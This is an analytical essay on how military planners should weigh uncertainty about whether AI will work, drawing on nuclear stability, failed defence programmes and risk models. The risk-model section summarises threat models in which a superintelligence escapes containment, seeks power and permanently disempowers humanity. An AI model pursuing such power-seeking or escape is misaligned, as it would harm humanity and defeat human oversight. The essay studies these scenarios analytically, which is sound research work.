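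Experience barely reassures them either. Their crews return from a year of patrols with no sign that anyone followed them. If the system doesn't work, the crews were bound to notice nothing. If it does work, it tracks submarines so quietly that there would still be a 95% chance of noticing nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the leaders should now put the chance that the system works at

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 29%

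After a quiet year, their estimate has fallen by one percentage point. The rival could say that its system is a failure, but it would say so even if the system worked. It may also prefer not to say so, because being feared gives it influence.

So the leaders look for protection elsewhere, perhaps by putting land-based missiles on alert or letting local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. The rival can see the missiles by satellite but can't tell that the leaders are acting out of fear. It thinks they are preparing to attack and raises its own alert, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry.

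A warning system might then mistakenly report incoming missiles. A Soviet system did this in 1983, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. A state that trusts its submarines to survive can wait to see whether anything explodes, because it could still retaliate after an attack. Leaders who think they may be about to lose their submarines have a reason to fire at once. Their false belief could therefore cause a nuclear war even though the submarines were safe.

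The same logic applies to AGI itself. Pruet and colleagues describe two nations, one of which is permanently behind in AI. If AI brings its benefits gradually, the nation that is behind has little reason to attack. If it expects a sudden and decisive advantage for its rival, it has a stronger reason to attack first, for example by destroying data centres. In the simplest version, where an attack is sure to work, attacking looks worthwhile when

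q × L > C

Here q is the believed probability that the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, L is the loss this would cause, and C is the cost of attacking. If L is five times C, a q above 20% is enough to favour attacking. If AGI is impossible, the rival has no chance of gaining this advantage from AGI, but leaders will still act on q.

Official language can strengthen that belief. In October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, President Trump directed the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A foreign analyst who reads that an American command has acquired "super intelligence" will have to work out whether the term refers to an ordinary AI product, such as a chatbot.

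### Progress, belief and risk

Beliefs about a technology can also be too low, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out how errors in both directions might follow one another. He divides the life of a new technology into three periods:

1. In the automation bias period, people think the technology works better than it does, so they stop checking it. In 2003 crews of Patriot air-defence missiles trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and they shot some down.
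2. In the trust gap period, the technology has improved but people, perhaps put off by accidents, think it works worse than it does. Union generals in the American Civil War kept to muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available.
3. In the calibrated period, experience has brought beliefs roughly into line with performance.

Horowitz expects the first period to be the most dangerous for nuclear stability. A government might trust an algorithm to detect missile launches, even though engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones. Or it might take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid, because it thinks AI can find enemy submarines. In the second period, the danger is that officers ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm.

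The risk also depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves quickly, systems may become reliable before armed forces have put many of them into dangerous jobs. If it improves very slowly, armed forces will probably see that the systems aren't ready. Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest in between, when enthusiasm is strong enough to get a system into service but serious faults remain. If AI gets good enough to impress ministers and then stops short of reliability for the reasons Bishop gives, that risk could last for decades.

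How much risk a government takes also depends on how safe it already feels. A government confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little to gain from letting algorithms speed up its nuclear decisions. The United States has that confidence and kept people aboard its new B-21 bomber. Russia is less confident and has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a huge warhead across an ocean. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be similarly tempted. So the governments with the most fragile forces, which are least able to withstand a mistake, may be the first to rely on machines that aren't reliable enough.

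Horowitz says there is too little evidence about AI in nuclear forces to test any of this. His scheme also assumes that experience will eventually correct mistaken beliefs, which is reasonable for rifles, because soldiers fire them every day. But nobody has fought a nuclear war or tried to sink another country's whole missile submarine force, so mistaken beliefs about either could last indefinitely.

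He is less worried about the submarines themselves. Small underwater drones have little power, can't easily send data through water and have to stay quiet to avoid detection. Watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take an enormous number of sensors, as well as better batteries, electronics and AI. Armed forces also want to keep control of their most destructive weapons, which makes them slow to hand decisions to a machine. If he is right, a frightened state's own engineers could give its leaders good reasons to put the chance of detection well below 30%.

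### Why hiding may stay easier than finding

In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argued that AI will not give armed forces a complete view of the battlefield. Generals have expected one for decades. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force, Ronald Fogleman, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period ended in 2025, and armies still hide moving targets from one another. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's 2025 review of the book, sets out Geist's two main reasons.

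First, the data may be false. A report of a submarine may come from a faulty sensor or an enemy agent. To decide which reports to ignore, analysts need a theory of which sources are reliable, and they can't get that theory from the reports alone, since any report that supports it may be false too.

Second, the computing required can grow faster than the data. If each report might be true or false, ten reports allow 1,024 combinations and forty allow about a trillion. More reports rule out some combinations, but the computer has to work out which ones. In the worst case, no computer could finish in time for the answer to be useful.

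Guerzhoy's objection to van Rooij's theorem applies here as well. Lin notes that the result covers only the worst case, that ordinary battles may be much easier, and that a computer can often find a nearly correct answer quickly. A nearly correct answer might be enough for a general who wants to know roughly where the enemy's tanks are, but not for a leader planning to destroy every missile submarine in a surprise attack, because a single missed submarine may carry dozens of warheads.

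Geist's strongest argument concerns deception, and it would hold even if the computing problem disappeared. A state whose submarines or launchers become easier to find can respond by building decoys, jamming sensors, feeding them false signals or changing its routes. When radar made bombers visible, air forces dropped strips of metal foil to confuse it and flew low to get beneath it. The hiding side also knows its own equipment best. It can simulate an attack on its own submarines and test tricks until the simulated attacker loses them, while the real attacker has to guess which trick it will meet. Geist therefore expects AI to help the hiding side more than the searching side.

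If so, better AI could make nuclear forces safer. The frightened state in the example could use it to design and test decoys, and its leaders might trust their submarines again even if they never learned whether the rival's system worked. But their confidence would be only as reliable as their simulation of the rival's sensors, and a rival with a real breakthrough would keep it secret.

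## Earlier military bets on technology that might not work

Armed forces have often funded technologies before anyone knew whether they would work. Four American bets made since 1983 were cancelled, missed their targets or delivered much less than their sponsors had promised. By contrast, the hydrogen bomb worked, although calculations had cast serious doubt on its first design.

### Strategic Computing

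DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) argued that the armed forces needed computers able to cope with surprises, and proposed to create them over the next decade. It gave the example of an air-defence radar in an earlier war. Enemy aircraft flew in groups of four and split up in four directions as they came over the horizon, a tactic the radar's designers had not foreseen. The radar followed the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The solution was simple, but programmers had to write it at home and fly it out to the radars, which took several days.

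DARPA bet mainly on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. It chose three projects to show what these systems could do.

| Project | What DARPA wanted | Computing it expected to need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | A scout that drives up to 50 km across country, at up to 60 km/h | 10 to 100 billion instructions a second for vision alone | Cancelled in 1988 |
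| Pilot's Associate | An adviser in the cockpit that understands speech | Rules running perhaps 100 times faster than in existing systems | Worked in a simulator, never entered service |
| Battle Management | Software that suggests what the enemy intends and compares plans for a fleet | About 10 billion instructions a second | In use with the Navy by 1987 |

The most powerful conventional computers of 1983 executed 30 to 40 million instructions a second, and the vehicle needed hundreds or thousands of times that speed. DARPA put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million in its summary and $500 million in a later chapter. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, calls it a ten-year, billion-dollar initiative.

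DARPA called its goals "achievable", but some of the people responsible for meeting them had doubts. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, which draws on Roland and Shiman, recounts how Clinton Kelly, who helped define the three projects, asked experienced machine-vision researchers what the vehicle could do and by when. He found their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and the two sides compromised. Ronald Ohlander, who oversaw DARPA's vision research, still thought the project "a real stretch". But DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed Congress would pay for more computer research only if it could see military products at the end.

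The vehicle passed its first test in May 1985. Its software found the edges of the road in the camera picture, calculated the centre line and steered along it. When a picture looked unreliable, the software used earlier ones. The vehicle covered about 1,000 metres in 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace, and steered from current pictures for about 85% of the way. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had planned itself, around gullies, bushes and rocks.

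These successes hid how fragile the software was. A change in the light could alter the vehicle's behaviour from one day to the next, and Time reported that it confused shadows with logs. The contractor, Martin Marietta, was always preparing for the next demonstration, and one obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. The Army had never asked for a robot scout, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA dropped the milestones after a panel reviewed the project in late 1987, and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The first phase had cost over $13 million.

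The Pilot's Associate got further. In a simulator in March 1988, it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot how to evade an attack. It needed three hours to compute half an hour of flight, but its developers expected faster computers to close that gap, and computers did improve about as fast as they had hoped. The project instead ended around 1991 because the software could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict where they would leave the aircraft.

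Battle Management was the clear success. Its developers installed a test version near Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same live data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried it and told the developers what to change. By 1987 it could do some tasks in 90 minutes that had taken the staff 15 hours.

DARPA therefore correctly predicted the speed of computers, which followed a measurable trend. But it also expected computers to see a landscape and read an opponent's moves, and nobody had a reliable method for either at any speed. The software at Pearl Harbor did calculations for officers who could check them. In *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern judges the whole programme's results to be mixed and suggests that it was too early for many of its goals.

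Work on driving continued at Carnegie Mellon University, which DARPA had paid to build a cheaper test vehicle. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, published a system that used a small neural network trained on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads instead of written rules. Two years later it was ready for the Pennsylvania Turnpike, and in 1995 a successor steered a vehicle for 98% of the way from Washington to San Diego. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits even the cancelled vehicle with the next major advance in off-road driving. In 2005 five robot vehicles finished a 212 km desert course in a DARPA race, more than ten years after the end of DARPA's original ten-year schedule.

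### A third of the aircraft by 2010

In section 220 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far inside enemy territory, should be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. A committee working on the bill added $246.3 million to speed up the technology.

The armed forces missed both targets by a wide margin. By 2010 armed drones were flying over Afghanistan every day, but they were slow and suited to skies without air defences. The bombers and strike fighters that would have attacked a well-defended country still had crews. In 2015 the Army owned thousands of small robots, many for dealing with bombs, but no fleet of uncrewed tanks or troop carriers.

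The section referred to "remotely controlled" technology, so vehicles without any AI would have counted, and missing the goal was not necessarily a failure of AI. Congress set the share and the date before any suitable aircraft existed. The first American drone built for such attacks, Boeing's X-45A, did not fly until 2002, and the Pentagon ended the programme that grew out of it in 2006. General Milley's forecast that armies will be one-third robotic uses the same fraction and is even less clear about what would count.

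### Future Combat Systems

The US Army bet a whole generation of equipment on technology that was not ready. The programme, Future Combat Systems (FCS), was the largest and most ambitious purchase the Army had ever planned. It combined 14 weapon systems and an advanced information network to make the Army lighter and more agile, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008). The lighter vehicles would carry less armour than a tank, but the Army assumed the network would protect crews by showing them where the enemy was before the enemy could shoot.

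By 2008 the programme should have been halfway through its development schedule and budget. GAO found that the Army had learned only as much as GAO would expect from a programme in early development, and that critical technologies were still immature. The Army disagreed. When GAO repeated its criticism in March 2009, generals disputed its findings on technology and cost, according to DefenceTalk's *GAO Report Mischaracterizes Army Efforts on FCS* (2009). One of them, Ross Thompson, said he didn't know how GAO had arrived at a cost increase of $21 billion.

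The following month the defense secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled the vehicles, which the Pentagon expected to cost over $87 billion. The Army had spent only a fraction of that. According to GAO, Gates had doubts about the design and worried that it did not reflect the lessons of close-quarters fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. A network that finds distant tanks offers little protection against a bomb buried in the road, so the assumption behind the thin armour was already failing in those wars. The Pentagon later cancelled the rest of the programme.

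GAO concluded that the Army could not have carried out the programme within reasonable limits of engineering, time or money. From the start, the programme had failed to meet the Pentagon's standards for mature technology. The vehicles grew heavier, the software grew longer and key parts of the network came late. In 2009, six years after development began, nobody knew whether the concept would work.

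No law of nature stood in the way of any of the 14 weapons. The difficulty lay partly in needing them all together. If each weapon and the network had a 95% chance of being ready on time, and a delay to one did not affect the others, the chance that all fifteen would be ready was

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

The Army had much less reason for confidence than that in several of the parts.

After FCS was cancelled, the Army tried to save parts of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* describes an October 2009 strategy to give units useful pieces of FCS every two years and develop another armoured vehicle. The Army gave up that vehicle too in 2014. The Pentagon approved production of the first pieces even though, as GAO reported, it had admitted that they were immature, unreliable and not performing as required. Officials wanted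 to get something to the troops quickly, and they treated poor test results the same way they had before the cancellation a year earlier.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983, hoping to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The United States spent roughly $30 billion on it over the next ten years. Some of the weapons it studied, such as lasers in space, depended on physics that nobody had shown to work at the necessary scale. David Parnas's objection was about the software, so it would have applied even if every laser had worked.

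When Parnas resigned from SDI's computing panel on 28 June 1985, he argued in the eight short essays of *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody could trust such software without a realistic test. This is the argument Lindsay cites. According to The New York Times (1985), Parnas had helped develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft, still worked for the Navy as a consultant, and did not object to weapons development in general. Wordyard (2007) summarises his claim as saying that engineers could not build the system to the government's requirements, which is narrower than saying that every kind of missile defence was impossible.

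John McCarthy, who had also argued with Searle about the Chinese room, drafted a letter that July saying that scientists who called reliable software for SDI impossible were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against it (McCarthy, 1985). The two sides debated in public at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written one of the first chatbots, against Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, the chairman of the panel Parnas had left. Bowyer (2002) turned the debate into teaching material for engineering students.

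Many supporters of SDI replied that a defence could be useful without being perfect. Suppose the Soviet Union fires 10,000 warheads and three layers of defence each stop 80% of those that reach them. The number that gets through is

10,000 × 0.2³ = 80

Eighty warheads would still destroy the country's largest cities, so the defence fails by Reagan's standard. But a much weaker defence is enough if the aim is only to protect American missiles from a surprise attack. Suppose the attacker sends two warheads at each of 1,000 missile silos, any warhead that arrives destroys its target, and a single layer of defence stops half of the warheads. A silo survives if the defence stops both of its warheads, which happens a quarter of the time. About 250 silos would therefore survive, and an attacker who expects 250 missiles in return has little reason to attack.

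This reply lowers the standard but doesn't remove Parnas's objection. Both calculations assume that the defence's chance of stopping each warhead is independent of the others, and software doesn't fail that way. If an unexpected decoy confuses a program that all three layers share, all 10,000 warheads may get through. Without a realistic test, nobody knows whether the assumed figure of 80% or 50% is right either. But the attacker doesn't know, and a cautious one might hold back, so a partial defence can deter an enemy even when its owner would be foolish to rely on it.

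SDI never produced a workable shield. The United States has since deployed interceptors designed to stop a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea, a far smaller task than the one Parnas assessed.

Supporters of SDI often say that it nevertheless helped to end the Cold War, because the Soviet Union could not keep up. Gerold Yonas, its first chief scientist, has always felt that it played some role, according to Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, examined official Soviet documents and found that the programme seriously worried Soviet officials but was not decisive in advancing arms control, and even complicated it. Podvig (2013) wrote that SDI led the Soviet Union to start several projects in the mid-1980s for new missiles that could overcome such a defence.

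The Soviet documents deserve more weight than American memories, since Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out that the literature had relied almost exclusively on American sources. The documents can't fully settle what Soviet leaders feared in private, or what they would have agreed to without SDI. But if Podvig is right about the missile projects, SDI caused the Soviet Union to build weapons even though the defence itself did not exist.

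### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials had to decide whether to develop a far more powerful weapon, which they called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to start the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An official paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* estimated that the Super would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, had a better than even chance of working and would take at least three years to develop.

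The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, opposed the hydrogen bomb project. Yet in its report of 30 October, the committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It could not give odds for any particular design and warned that many tests might be needed. It objected mainly to what the weapon would do, and two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it an evil thing in any light. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to build it with the highest priority. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) also put the odds of success at better than 50-50. The two sides agreed about feasibility but disagreed about whether success would make the country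 safer.

In January 1950 Truman ordered work to continue, but the design soon ran into trouble. An atomic explosion would ignite one end of a cylinder of deuterium, and the burning had to spread to the other end by itself. Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated by hand that igniting it would take far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than its designers had assumed. Making tritium in reactors left them producing less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. Further calculations by Fermi and Ulam suggested that the burning would die out anyway. Los Alamos (1950), the laboratory responsible for the work, reported that as of August it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense.

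In early 1951 Ulam and Edward Teller found another way. They proposed using the energy of an atomic explosion to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. Compressed fuel burns faster, so more of it can react before the bomb blows itself apart. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a device based on this idea. It was too large to be a practical weapon, but it exploded with about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1954 the country had hydrogen bombs that an aircraft could carry.

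The 1949 forecasts were therefore accurate about power and timing, even though the design everyone then had in mind did not work. The advisers had been betting on the whole field, including ideas nobody had thought of yet. A panel asked in August 1950 about the cylinder of deuterium alone would have been right to give much worse odds.

### What the cases can teach

DARPA's vehicle shows that a missed deadline is weak evidence that a technology is impossible. Critics in 1988 could fairly say that machines had failed to drive themselves across country as promised, but anyone who concluded that machines never would was proved wrong within twenty years. Dreyfus had drawn the same kind of conclusion about chess. A missed deadline can still ruin a plan. An army that had disbanded its scouts in 1993, expecting robots to replace them, would have had neither scouts nor robots for more than a decade.

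Ulam's hydrogen bomb calculations were careful and correct, but they ruled out only one design, and a different one worked. Larson's claim that no known method lets computers think of new explanations is limited in the same way, because a new method might succeed. Searle's argument about understanding covers every program, so a new program would not get around it. Parnas's argument covers any software that has to meet Reagan's requirement without a realistic test, so a cleverer program would not get around it either, though reducing the requirement might.

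Optimists can also read too much into the hydrogen bomb, since its success does not show that every blocked design has a working alternative. Physicists have been trying to generate electricity from controlled fusion since the early 1950s. They knew that fusion was possible, just as AI researchers know that brains produce intelligence, and they have tried many designs, but as of 2026 no fusion power station sells electricity.

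Four disappointments and one success also do not mean that such bets fail 80% of the time. People remember these cases because they were expensive, dramatic or embarrassing. Suppose a ministry makes 100 bets on uncertain technology and 40 of them fail. If historians write about half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, they will describe 20 failures and 6 successes. Their readers would put the failure rate at 77% instead of 40%. Failures can also be undercounted, since armed forces may keep quiet about them.

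Even within Strategic Computing, the robot that mistook shadows for logs makes a better story than the planning software at Pearl Harbor. A fair count of successes and failures would have to start from a list of programmes drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. It would also have to record what each programme promised, because a programme can look like a success or a failure depending on which of its promises people remember.

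## How a risk analysis should weigh the chance of impossibility

Past bets on uncertain technology give no reliable failure rate to apply to AI, and none of the arguments for impossibility is conclusive. A planner therefore has to estimate the probability that AI is feasible, however roughly. Some analyses of AI risk instead assume that the technology will exist, or that it won't, and that assumption can determine their conclusions.

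### Feasibility in a risk model

Engineers who study how a nuclear power station could fail often draw a fault tree. They put the accident at the top and the events and conditions that could cause it underneath. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, while an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree of this kind in which the accident is a superintelligence that takes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

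1. A superintelligence that arises through repeated self-improvement is possible.
2. People build a "seed" AI that can start the process.
3. Nobody manages to contain it.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It does not adopt safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum note that researchers disagree about the first condition, both whether such a superintelligence is physically possible and whether people could build it. They give no probabilities.

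Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, put numbers into the tree to show how an analyst can combine experts who disagree. Their experts were the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. On whether people will fail to give the machine safe goals, they thought Bostrom's arguments implied a probability of 90% and Goertzel's 40%. They found Goertzel more convincing and gave him a weight of 0.7 against 0.3:

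0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

In the same way, they got 0.51 for a failure of containment and 0.905 for a machine that does not adopt safe goals by itself. The probability of catastrophe was then

1 × 1 × 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 × 1 ≈ 25%

The three probabilities set to 1 are that superintelligence is possible, that someone builds a seed AI, and that nothing deters them. Baum and colleagues say they chose these values "without any justification" and that the resulting 25% is probably too high. They think superintelligence is probably possible but that nobody may ever build the seed AI. A sceptic who accepted all their other numbers but gave possibility a 15% chance would put the risk of catastrophe at just under 4%. Disagreement about possibility, which the calculation leaves out, can therefore change the result by a factor of almost seven, compared with a factor of five between using only Bostrom's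 arguments (51%) and only Goertzel's (10%).

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does give feasibility a number. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation, and set out a chain of premises that ends with AI systems permanently taking power from humanity by 2070. According to the first premise, it will become "possible and financially feasible" by then to build systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. He put this at 65%. He then estimated each later premise on the supposition that the earlier ones were true:

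| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power permanently | 40% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for all but his last premise, including the premise that AI is feasible, multiply to 5.4%. The last premise is that the outcome the others describe would be an existential catastrophe. Including it brought his estimate to about 5%, which he raised to over 10% in 2022. If he had taken feasibility for granted, the 5.4% would have been 8.3%.

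Carlsmith's first premise is closer to what a planner needs than Barrett and Baum's first condition because it includes a cost and a date. A machine that nobody can afford before 2150 would meet their condition, which requires only that it be possible, but not his. Carlsmith thought a probability below 10% for his premise would be "weirdly confident". He also warned that the difficulty of forecasting does not justify tacitly assuming that the probability is very low.

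Because the risk estimate multiplies the probabilities of several conditions, an analyst who sets feasibility to zero makes the whole estimate zero, and nobody has a reason to study the other conditions. Later evidence can't raise a probability of zero, because Bayes' theorem updates a probability by multiplying it by a number that depends on the evidence. Someone who was certain in 2025 that no machine could learn an unfamiliar game would have had to explain away every score on ARC-AGI-3. An analyst who is certain that AI is feasible has the same problem, because they would treat every missed deadline as a delay.

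These models treat a working machine as the danger. For a navy that plans to send ships to sea without crews, the danger is that the machine never works, and feasibility then belongs under an OR gate. Suppose the fleet will be unable to fight in 2040 if the AI turns out to be infeasible (30%), if the shipyards are late (20%) or if an enemy learns to disable the ships (10%). If these are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

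1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 50%

A planner who assumes feasibility leaves out the 0.7 and gets 28%. This assumption understates the risk here, although it overstates the risk in Carlsmith's chain.

### When the proof itself may be wrong

A reader who finds an impossibility proof convincing may think that zero is the right number after all. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why it isn't. They were writing about the safety of particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the earth. Suppose scientists calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, they have calculated the chance of a catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. The overall chance is

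P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the event, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

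One chance in a thousand is a modest allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts have also made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked how lithium-7, one of the ingredients, would react, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that an accelerator would cause a black-hole disaster, but no human reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small.

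Ord and colleagues mention the special case in which experts call something completely impossible. Then P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) need not be. Let X be the event that a machine can do a certain military job by a certain date. A planner is 70% confident in a proof that it can't, and thinks the chance would be 50% if the proof turned out to be flawed. The chance that the machine can do the job is then

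0 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

A planner who thinks the sceptics are probably right should still allow about a one-in-seven chance that they are wrong and artificial intelligence will work.

To judge how reliable an argument is, Ord and colleagues divide it into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. This division is useful for examining the proofs about AI, because critics such as Guerzhoy and Chalmers have mostly attacked the models. A planner who asks a mathematician to check the algebra in such a proof will therefore learn little about whether it applies to a ship.

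The chance of success if the proof fails is even harder to estimate. Even if the proof is flawed, the machine may still come too late or cost too much. Lowering the estimated chance of success from 50% to 20% reduces overall feasibility to 6%, while raising it to 90% increases feasibility to 27%.

A feasibility estimate of zero is also correct only if the proof rules out the job itself. If a machine has a 50% chance of finding enough mines whether or not Searle is right about understanding, feasibility is 50%.

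Further arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the remaining doubt. Physicists who assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create dangerous black holes gave several arguments that it was safe, so that if one failed, another would still hold. Suppose the planner finds a second proof that AI can't do the job and is 50% confident in it. If the two proofs fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, and the chance that AI can do the job falls to 7.5%. But arguments about AI often share premises. Van Rooij's theorem and Landgrebe and Smith's argument both apply to a military job only if a machine must reproduce human behaviour to do it. If that premise is false, both fail, so the second adds very little.

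The same correction applies to confident optimists. Suppose a forecaster extrapolates a trend and gets 99%, but is only 70% sure that the trend will continue and would otherwise say 50%. The forecaster should then say 84%.

### What experts expect

Surveys of experts are another source for the number, though the answers depend heavily on the question. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, questioned a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that

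- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job; and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both answered 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert put it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

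The experts' remaining 20% covers the chance that AGI is impossible, but also the chance that it arrives in 2110, costs six times as much as people, or is not recognised by half the panel. The 80% is not an estimate for any particular weapon either. The definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so a machine could meet it without being able to repair a pump at sea.

For planning, the chance of AGI by a given date matters more than the overall chance of 80%. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A ministry that used the 80% figure to design a fleet for 2040 would overestimate the chance of AGI by then by a factor of about four.

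Some older surveys let people answer "never". In a quick poll at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of the 123 respondents said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. A few years later, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. About 4% answered "never" when asked for the year by which this would be 50% likely, and about 16% did when asked for the year by which it would be 90% likely. Part of the drop from 41% must come from the change of question, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of human intelligence, and the people asked were also different.

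People can give different probabilities for questions that seem to mean the same thing. Carlsmith cites a 2017 survey that asked experts how likely it was that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. The median answer was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the form of the question. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, it was 3% or 10%. Very small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a survey about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when the question asked for odds of one in some number and included examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

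In a 2025 survey by AAAI, a society of AI researchers, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up" current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, as Frank Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*. The question covered only present methods, and better ones could still succeed before 2100, so the survey may not contradict the forecasting panel. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 67% of the 475 respondents worked in universities. They also answered before the rapid progress of 2026.

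The forecasting panel's median hides a wide range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel has also tended to underestimate short-term progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier round, reports that AI systems' benchmark scores had outpaced most members' near-term forecasts. In the 2026 round, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and a new model came close to that before the survey closed. This gives some reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, but forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks could still overestimate how quickly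 AI will improve in operations at sea.

A planner should avoid counting the sceptics' arguments twice. Experts who answer 80% have presumably already allowed for the chance that AGI is impossible, so their figure is an estimate of P(X). Multiplying it by 0.3, the chance that a proof is flawed, would allow for impossibility twice.

### Is it safer to assume that superintelligence is coming?

Some strategists would rather not estimate a probability. In 2017 Patrick Sullivan, a US Army lieutenant colonel studying at the Army War College, argued in War Room that national strategy should treat superintelligence as a realistic threat. He gave some evidence, including the growth of computing power and an informal 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes. But he thought perhaps the strongest argument for assuming that superintelligence will emerge was "the risk of being wrong if we assume that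 it will not". He argued that people who failed to prepare for it would probably have no place in the world that followed.

Sullivan compares only two of the four possible outcomes, being prepared and being unprepared when superintelligence arrives. He doesn't account for the loss if it never arrives, in which case the preparations may have used up money, people and political attention needed for other threats.

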